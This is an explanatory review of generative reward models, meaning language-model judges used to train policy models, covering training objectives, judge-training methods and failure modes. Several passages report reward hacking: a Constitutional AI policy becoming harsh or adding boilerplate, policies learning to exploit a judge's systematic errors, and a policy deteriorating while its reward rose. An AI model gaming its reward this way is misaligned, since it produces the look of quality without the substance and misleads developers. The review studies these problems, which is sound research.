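# Generative Reward Models as Training Signals for Policy Models: Pipeline Design and Failure Modes

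## What a generative reward model is and how it fits into training

A generative reward model is a language model that grades the answers of another language model during training. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, then writes a judgement in ordinary text, sometimes after several paragraphs of reasoning. Software converts the judgement into the reward that the other model learns from. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call the grader a judge for short.

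Developers usually build a conversational model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives it a general command of language, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to follow instructions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a sum, the reward can come from comparing the answer with the known result. An essay or a piece of advice has no known result, and most generative reward models are used for tasks like these.

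### One prompt through the loop

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean". The policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." Another is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The judge receives the prompt, both answers and instructions for comparing them. The paper's trained judge wrote that the second answer was more detailed but named three species where the user had asked for two, and it chose the first. A language model without this training credited the second answer with a more comprehensive list.

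The verdict is text, so software has to convert it into a number. It might record 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or use the probability that the judge assigned to the letter "A". An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the winning answer slightly more probable and the losing one slightly less. The updated policy answers the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

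A single training run involves many such judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order. Over 460 steps, that comes to roughly 177,000 judgements, far too many for people to check one by one. The stories also change as the policy learns, so the judge soon has to grade stories rather different from those its developers tested it on.

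### Scalar and generative reward models

The older design is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a trained output layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The training data are pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

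$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

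where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Note that only differences enter this loss. A model that added a hundred points to every answer to one prompt would fit the data just as well, so nothing in the loss makes scores comparable across prompts. Mahan and colleagues point out that earlier work dealt with this by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

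A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output. The prompt asks which answer is better, and training raises the probability of the correct verdict token $I$, say "A" or "B":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

This is the same next-token loss that developers use in supervised fine-tuning, where $\pi_\phi$ denotes the probabilities the judge assigns. It needs no special architecture and does not assume that each answer has its own score. A judge can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, note that such cycles arise in practice. This generality can also be a problem, because the policy's training algorithm may need one consistent number per answer.

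A judge trained only on the loss above is a direct-verdict judge: it outputs the letter and stops. A reasoning judge first writes an analysis $z$ and then gives a verdict that depends on it. One way to train it is to apply the next-token loss to both parts, which adds a term for the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \log \pi_\phi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, z)\big]$$

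Judges can also grade one answer at a time. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) asks the model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the reasoning version, the model writes 32 separate analyses of the same solution, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" across them.

### From rewards to an updated policy

Whichever kind of reward model supplies $r$, the usual aim of training is to raise the expected reward while keeping the policy $\pi_\theta$ near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began:

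$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Because the reward is only a proxy for quality, the KL penalty is used to limit reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the training reward without raising the quality that developers meant it to measure. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a mild case. After too much training against a harmlessness reward, the policy became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or attached boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. A larger $\beta$ limits this kind of drift but also limits useful learning.

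Much of the recent work on judges optimises the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, or rollouts, and the reward model scores them all. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the last less probable, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs another model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory that the extra model would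 occupy (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). However, GRPO requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

A uniformly generous or strict judge does no harm, because subtracting the group average removes the offset. But dividing by the standard deviation makes small score differences count as much as large ones. Two answers with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 receive the same advantages, +1 and −1, as two with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. When all the scores are equal, the prompt provides no training signal.

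Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs and needs no scores at all. The judge names a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, and the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with each answer scored by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Scoring by this ratio builds in the restraint that a KL penalty provides. Ordinary DPO uses a dataset of pairs that developers collected beforehand, while online DPO takes its pairs from the current policy. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Raychev and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and discarded pairs where the judge picked a different answer each time.

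In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the online and offline versions on a summarisation task. Human raters preferred the online policy's summary 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The offline policy had begun to deteriorate after about 3,500 steps. Fresh pairs probably explain much of the difference, but the labeller also changed, from humans for the offline pairs to a large language model for the online ones.

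### Why developers turned to written judgements

Developers have good reason to check answers with rules where they can. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward system that tests code by running it and compares the final answers to some maths problems with known results. DeepSeek used these checks because it considered them resistant to manipulation. When a question has a known answer that can be worded in different ways, a reward model decides whether the response matches it. For creative writing, the reward model judges from the question and the response alone. To reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek trained this model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward.

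The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks is not sharp. A rule can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form, which may be why *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, reports an average gain of 2.0% on science and maths tasks from replacing a rule-based maths checker with a model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends the idea to subjects outside maths and code, using a generative model to compare each response with a reference answer. Having a reference makes judging much easier. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a judge with 27 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy on checkable questions when given the correct answer. This mostly tests the judge's ability to match answers, so it indicates little about how the judge would rate open-ended work such as a poem.

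Reasoning helps a generative reward model catch errors that are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues give a school maths problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A conventional scoring model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote out the calculation step by step, found the mistake and returned an average score of 0.0015.

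Developers can also change what a judge rewards by rewriting its instructions, whereas a scalar model would need new labels and retraining. When Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the quality of its answers stayed above the starting model's.

A generative judge is not the better choice at every size. Writing an analysis takes far more computation than producing one number, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found scalar models more accurate at 7 to 8 billion parameters. But generative models improved a good deal between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion.

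### From AI feedback to trained judges

In 2022, Constitutional AI used a language model's judgements indirectly, to train the scalar reward model that supplied the reward. Bai and colleagues showed a language model two answers along with one of 16 written principles and asked which answer was less harmful. They trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They also tried having the labelling model reason first, but it then assigned almost all the probability to one answer. They had to clamp its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to stop the policy from learning more extreme responses.

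In February 2024, Guo and colleagues removed the intermediate model and had a language model pick the better responses during training. They prompted this judge but did not train it for the task. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier in *Generative Verifiers*, using correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems. They tested it by Best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. This raised the share of school maths problems solved in one test set from 73% to 93.4%. The model writing the solutions was not trained on the verifier's scores, so it could not drift towards the verifier's mistakes.

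In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues applied generative judges to preference rather than correctness. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the labels on held-out pairs 52% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Training brought the direct-verdict judge to about 73–74%, level with a scalar model. A reasoning judge reached the same level when trained on both its successful and its failed analyses, but stayed at 67% when trained on the successful ones alone. The case for generative judges rested more on unfamiliar data, where Mahan and colleagues report an advantage of 10 to 45% over Bradley–Terry models. All of these figures measure static accuracy, meaning agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers, and not how good a policy becomes after thousands of updates against the judge.

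### Use in production systems

Companies have since adopted the method for models they release. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, August 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as systems whose technical reports point to rubric-like criteria, meaning written lists of what a good answer should contain. This category is broader than training against a judge. The survey does identify a generative reward model in DeepSeek-V4, which the developers used for tasks that are hard to verify. For GLM-5, it mentions criteria for chat and role-playing data, such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. *Step 3.5 Flash* is a clearer example, with a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response wherever no automatic check exists.

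Shan and Shao call these practices "often only partially documented" and leave a fuller account to later research. All four of their systems come from Chinese developers, so the list is weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Their summary of production use also includes no measure of how much a judge contributed to the finished model. *Step 3.5 Flash* does report one relevant result. In 200 training steps on an internal model, an augmented version of the judge beat the plain version by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark. This result compares two generative judges, so it doesn't show how either would have performed against a scalar reward model.

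## Training the judge: labels, data and objectives

Any capable language model can be prompted to judge which of two answers is better, but its verdicts may be only a little better than chance. To train a better judge, developers need examples with known verdicts. They must choose where those verdicts come from, whose answers to include, and whether to train the judge on the verdict alone or also on the reasoning behind it.

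### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of labels is people. HelpSteer3, a public dataset used in several of the studies below, contains annotators' preferences between pairs of answers, along with written critiques. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that datasets with both are scarce. Most preference data records which answer won but not why.

Votes are a cheaper source of labels. Raychev and colleagues took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. This model became their gold evaluator, the stand-in for true quality in their experiments, and they used it to label about 21,800 pairs for training smaller judges. A small judge that copied the gold evaluator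 perfectly would still pick the story with fewer votes in about a fifth of pairs. But the researchers could use the gold evaluator to judge any new story without collecting votes.

Developers can also construct pairs so that the better answer is known in advance. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built all 22,000 training pairs for Meta's *J1* this way. For 5,000 maths problems, they sampled solutions from a language model and used those with wrong final answers as the losing answers. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they had a language model write a distorted version of each prompt and answer it, then used that response as the losing answer to the original prompt.

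This makes an open-ended task checkable, but the losing answers are unusual in that they respond to the wrong request. Choosing between two answers that both respond to the right request is harder, and the skill learned from these pairs may transfer only partly to it. Training raised the accuracy of J1's 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer is objectively correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs with human preference labels. The 8-billion-parameter judge, which started much lower, gained about four points on both kinds of pairs.

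A stronger language model can also serve as a teacher and label answers directly. The judge then learns some of the teacher's mistakes, but the teacher can label any answer, including new ones from the policy. The RLLM experiments below suggest that this ability matters a good deal.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

A label identifies the better answer but does not supply the analysis that a reasoning judge should write. Reinforcement learning can train the judge without example analyses. The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and the algorithm reinforces those that end in the verdict that matches the label. During this stage, the judge is itself a policy with a verifiable reward, even when it grades open-ended answers such as poems.

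J1 trains its judge using GRPO with a simple reward. For each pair, the judge writes five analyses, and each earns 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO. On a benchmark that combines human preferences with correctness, J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1% at 8 billion parameters; at 70 billion, they scored 69.6% and 67.9%. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, so the DPO version had not improved on it at that size.

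J1's training batches included both orders of every pair to reduce position bias, but the 8-billion-parameter judge still changed its verdict on 36.8% of the correctness pairs when the answers were swapped. A variant rewarded an analysis only if the judge chose correctly in both orders. This cut the reversals to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell by less than a percentage point.

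A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot bias it. Training one would normally require a correct score for every answer, and such scores are hard to collect. J1 uses pairwise labels instead. The judge scores the two answers separately from 0 to 10, and both outputs earn a reward if the better answer received the higher score. At 8 billion parameters, this judge ranked 53.8% of the correctness pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%. That is better than the pairwise judge's 43.9% when it must be right in both orders, but worse than its 58–59% in a single order.

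*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that first writes principles suited to the prompt, such as factual accuracy for one question and tone for another. It then critiques the answers against these principles and scores each from 1 to 10. A preliminary experiment gave the developers a reason to train the principles as well as the scores. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model scored 59.1% on a set of difficult chat comparisons without principles, 64.0% with its own principles, and 68.0% with principles selected because they had led another model to correct verdicts. On a set of instruction-following tasks, its own principles made no difference, and the selected ones added about a point.

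In the first of DeepSeek-GRM's two training stages, a model judges each example several times. The developers discard the judgements with wrong verdicts, along with any example that the model always got right, and fine-tune on the rest. When every attempt at an example fails, they can put the correct verdict in the prompt and keep the resulting judgement. The paper notes that with this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Because the prompt already contained the answer, the model had less need to work it out.

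The second stage is GRPO. A judgement receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly above all the others, and −1 otherwise. The principles receive no separate reward, so they improve only to the extent that better principles lead to better verdicts.

Once trained, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. The sum of 32 judgements can distinguish hundreds of levels, instead of the ten that one judgement allows. A separate scalar model, trained to recognise sound judgements, helps filter out poor ones. According to figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, 32 judgements with this filter raised accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, from 86.0% to 90.4%. Doing this for every answer in a long training run would take a great deal of compute.

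Both J1 and DeepSeek-GRM made their case on benchmarks for judges. J1's evaluation did not include training a policy.

### Comparing the objectives

Published judges differ in size, data and starting model, so their scores are weak evidence of which training objective works best. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) holds the starting model and preference data fixed. Its own method fine-tunes the model on 707 carefully chosen examples, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and then applies reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on either of two sets of human preferences.

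| Training method | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct verdict | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Supervised, reasoning and verdict | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Scalar model (Bradley–Terry) | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

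Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, but its lead over a scalar model ranged from 0.2 to 8 points. Think-J's scores are also slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried an offline and an online version and reported whichever did better. Supervised training on verdicts gave inconsistent results. On one dataset, Qwen reached 83.5% while Llama scored barely above chance.

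Raychev and colleagues found a much larger gap between objectives. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in three ways and measured how often it agreed with their gold evaluator on pairs of stories:

| Recipe for the 4B judge | Agreement with gold evaluator |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Distillation from a 32B model | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

STaR fine-tunes the judge on those of its own analyses that reached the right verdict, while distillation fine-tunes it on a larger model's analyses. Both teach the judge to imitate reasoning. GRPO also makes the reasoning behind wrong verdicts less likely, which may account for much of the difference. Similarly, Mahan and colleagues had earlier found that their reasoning judge improved only after they trained it on failed analyses as well as successful ones.

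Readers' taste probably matters here too. A general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model can write a sensible analysis of two stories without being able to predict which one Reddit users would vote for. A student trained to imitate such analyses learns the style of criticism but not the preferences in the labels. Judges trained with supervised learning on only the verdicts from the same labels also far outperformed untrained judges, so supervised learning itself was not the obstacle.

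The comparison covers one model size and one kind of writing, and the gold evaluator is a model from the same family. Higher agreement also did not reliably lead to better policies, as a later section discusses.

### Why a consistency bonus cancelled out

Raychev and colleagues also tried to reward their judge for giving the same verdict in both orders. The judge wrote eight analyses of each pair in each order. A correct analysis earned one point, plus a second point if most analyses were correct in both orders. This incentive had practically no effect on what the judge learned.

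To see why, take the group $g$ of eight analyses for one pair in one order. Let $a_i$ be 1 if analysis $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bonus depends on the two majorities, so either every correct analysis in the group gets it or none does. The reward is therefore

$$r_i = c_g\, a_i$$

where $c_g$ is 2 if the pair earned the bonus and 1 if it did not. Multiplying every reward by $c_g$ multiplies the group's mean $\bar{a}_g$ and its standard deviation $s_g$ by the same factor. With a tiny constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator to prevent division by zero, the GRPO advantage becomes

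$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{c_g a_i - c_g \bar{a}_g}{c_g s_g + \epsilon} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}_g}{s_g + \epsilon / c_g}$$

Apart from the negligible $\epsilon$ term, $c_g$ cancels out. Suppose six of the eight analyses are correct. Without the bonus, the rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the correct analyses get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. With the bonus, the rewards are 2 and 0. The mean and standard deviation both double, to 1.5 and about 0.87, so the advantages stay the same.

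Raychev and colleagues report this and do not attribute any of the judge's improvement to the bonus. J1's stricter rule avoids the problem. Under it, a correct analysis gets no reward if the judge is wrong when the responses are shown in the other order, so the reward is no longer a fixed multiple of accuracy.

Constant offsets also cancel, so DeepSeek-GRM's rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0 would. The same reasoning may apply to a J1 experiment that added a penalty for wrong verdicts. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. If J1 used the standard normalisation and penalised every wrong verdict equally, the two versions received essentially identical training signals. The differences would then be mostly chance, and a gap of several points between two judges on a small benchmark would mean little.

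### Training on the policy's own answers

All the judges described so far were trained on answers from sources other than the policy, such as Reddit users or unrelated language models. During policy training, however, a judge evaluates only the policy's answers. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues), a later Meta project that builds on J1, tests whether training the judge on those answers from the start helps.

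Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, and their judge started as Qwen3-32B. They chose maths problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, such as expressions that can be written in many forms. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, marked each one right or wrong. After balancing the numbers of right and wrong solutions, the researchers had 18,774 labelled examples. They trained the judge on these with GRPO, rewarding it when its mark matched GPT-OSS-120B's. The judge's accuracy on held-out solutions rose from 70.3% to 81.1%.

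They then trained the policy on 3,000 problems for up to 1,000 steps. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the judge graded each one without a reference answer. The table shows the policy's average score on five sets of competition problems, along with results for other reward sources.

| Source of reward | Judge accuracy | Policy's maths average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
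| Best of three scalar reward models (7B) | – | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 56.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | 56.9 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | – | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 70.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | – | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | – | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 81.1 | 43.4 |

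The policy's score rose from 35.2 to 43.4 with the trained judge and to 41.9 with the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge, so training the judge accounts for only 1.5 of the 8.2 points gained. This is much smaller than the 11-point gain in the judge's accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the policy can't learn from a problem when its eight solutions are all correct or all wrong, even with a perfect judge.

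The trained judge outperformed its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which produced all the labels but took the policy only to 41.3 when used as a judge. The comparison with the three scalar models is less informative, because they were about a quarter of the trained judge's size. The only generative judge close to their size, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama, did no better than they did, at 35.7. But the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat all four, despite being much smaller.

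The source of the answers used to train the judge mattered more than whether the judge was trained at all. Judges trained on answers from Llama or Qwen3-8B got better at judging held-out answers from the same model, but they produced slightly worse policies than an untrained judge did. Different models make different mistakes, and skill at spotting Llama's seems to transfer poorly to a small Qwen model. The other model's strength alone does not explain the result, since Llama's answers were easier to judge than the policy's and Qwen3-8B's were harder.

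These differences are small given that each contest has only about 30 problems. The judge trained on Llama's answers matched the on-policy judge on three of the five contests, and almost all of its deficit comes from the other two. Compared with the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge, the on-policy judge gained 6.6 points on one contest, or about two problems, and lost 3.5 on another. The direction of the effect is plausible, but estimating its size precisely would take repeated runs.

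Training on the policy's own answers also failed to help when the judge was as small as the policy. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own model's solutions moved its accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.9%. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, guessing would score about 50%. The policy it trained ended at 37.8, a point lower than with the untrained judge. A model that often can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether a solution works, which would leave few correct analyses for reinforcement learning to build on. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the policy, but they tested only two judge sizes in this way, so it's unclear how much more capable.

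The untrained small judge raised the policy from 35.2 to 38.8 despite being only 57% accurate. That accuracy is poor for grading any one solution, but if the errors are fairly random, they partly cancel over thousands of judgements. Systematic errors would not, because the policy can learn to produce solutions that trigger them.

Giving the judge a reference answer raised its accuracy after training to 92.4%, but the policy still ended at 43.2, no better than without references. With a rule-based checker, the policy reached only 35.7 on the same problems, which the researchers had picked because the checker could not handle them. On problems the checker could handle, the policy reached 39.6 with the checker and 40.9 with the judge.

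For open-ended requests, the researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge without training it. This judge raised the policy's win rate on a common chat benchmark from 39.2% to 49.2%, while the better of two scalar reward models reached 47.2%. The researchers left on-policy judge training in this setting for later work, so the evidence for such training comes from maths, where a teacher can label answers as right or wrong with some confidence.

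### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

Every objective described so far either rewards the judge for its verdict or trains it to imitate reasoning that led to a correct verdict. With only two answers to choose from, a judge can often be right for a poor reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. One answer is warm and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the warm answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan.

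The judge's analysis matters even though the policy receives only the reward. If the analysis reflects what actually drives the verdict, a judge that favors an answer for its bullet points will also reward bullet points where they don't help. Over thousands of answers, training will then push the policy toward adding them, which is far easier than learning tact.

Lai and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, call this spurious correctness. They measure it as a share of the judge's correct verdicts:

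$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with unsound reasoning}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

Gemini 3 Pro assessed whether the judge's reasoning was sound by writing a reference explanation for each pair and checking whether the judge's analysis identified the same decisive factors. On HelpSteer3, an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right 74.1% of the time, but 40.0% of its correct verdicts rested on unsound reasoning by this measure.

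Reinforcement learning on verdicts made the reasoning worse. The same judge's accuracy rose to 75.5%, but spurious correctness rose to 46.9%, and the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in a judge that writes a rubric and compares the answers on each criterion. Outcome-only training raised its verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge appeared to pick a winner first and then declare that answer better on one criterion after another.

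These measurements depend on treating one explanation as the right one. People can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, and an analysis that differs from Gemini's is not necessarily wrong. For datasets without human critiques, Gemini was also told which answer had won before it explained why, so its explanations may be rationalisations. Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest models tend to agree with the references. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had a spurious rate of only 11.7% on HelpSteer3, which is fair evidence that the references are not arbitrary. Gemini's own rate of 5.6% is weaker evidence because it was compared with itself.

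### Ways to supervise the reasoning

Lai and colleagues' R-Align gives the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and another model confirms that its reasoning matches the reference. GPT-OSS-120B replaced Gemini as the checker during training because Gemini would have been too expensive for so many checks. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, R-Align cut spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%.

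A single pass-or-fail check says nothing about which part of an analysis went wrong. The method of Chen and colleagues, STEP-GRM, examines each criterion separately. For every criterion $i$ in its rubric, the judge gives a local verdict $\ell_i$, which can be A, B or a tie. A separate model, the probe, sees the two answers and that one criterion, and gives its own verdict $\ell_i^{p}$. The judge earns the share of criteria on which the two agree:

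$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\ell_i = \ell_i^{p}\big]$$

The probe is not given the judge's final choice. A judge that awards every criterion to the answer it chose therefore loses credit wherever the probe rates the two answers as tied or the other one as better. Chen and colleagues also keep the probe fixed during training so that it can't become more like the judge.

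STEP-GRM also aims to improve the judge's choice of criteria. After the judge writes an evaluation, the same model recomputes the probability of each word with a high-quality rubric in its prompt. Training reinforces the words that the rubric makes more likely. The finished judge needs neither the rubric nor the probe. Its accuracy on individual criteria reached 65.8%, compared with 54.3% under outcome-only training. Final verdicts improved less, with the 4-billion-parameter version averaging 79.7% on two judge benchmarks, compared with 78.3% for the outcome-only version.

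Both methods rely heavily on explanations by other models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, started from 12,000 human critiques and tried to extend what they contain to 48,000 pairs that had only a preference label. They trained a helper model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper compares the judge's critique with this list and counts the points it covers correctly ($m$), the points it misses ($u$) and the points it gets wrong ($e$). The quality score is

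$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so that an error costs twice as much as an omission. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge earns nothing for quality if its verdict is wrong. If the verdict is correct, it earns 1 plus a weighted $q$, which lets training distinguish a good critique from a lucky guess.

EnGRICH also uses pairs on which every attempt fails, which normally give GRPO no training signal. The judge revises one failed critique using a list of the points it missed or got wrong, without being told which answer won. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the failed attempt and gives the group a positive example. A 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.3% across seven judge benchmarks with EnGRICH, compared with 67.4% with outcome-only GRPO.

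*Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which studies judges of answers about images, rewarded a judge's rubric if a separate, fixed model could use it to identify the better answer. On one benchmark this raised the judge's accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%, with little or no change on two others. When the researchers first gave the separate model extra reinforcement learning on its own verdicts, the judge reached only 73.4%. Perhaps the separate model had learned to find the better answer regardless of the rubric, in which case its success would reveal little about the rubric's quality. These results, too, measure only judge accuracy.

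### Effects on the policy

R-Align has the most thorough policy experiments of these methods. Lai and colleagues used different judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy started at 53.9. The results depended on how the researchers had trained the judge:

| Judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
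|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone improved its benchmark accuracy but barely helped the policy, and at 8 billion parameters slightly harmed it. Policies trained with R-Align scored about two points higher than those trained with the outcome-only judge, at both judge sizes. Most of the policy's improvement was in conversation, where language models also do the grading. Its maths and science scores mostly stayed level or fell slightly. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, R-Align avoided most of a steep drop on one maths contest, where the policy fell from 67.6 to 58.3 under the outcome-only judge but only to 64.2 under R-Align.

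Lai and colleagues also checked which judge statistic best predicted the policy's average score. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning. The 0.95 comes from only a handful of judges, most of them variants of the same two models, but RRM-32B, which is not one of those variants, also fits the pattern. It was about as accurate as the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts were spurious, and the policy it trained deteriorated while its reward kept rising.

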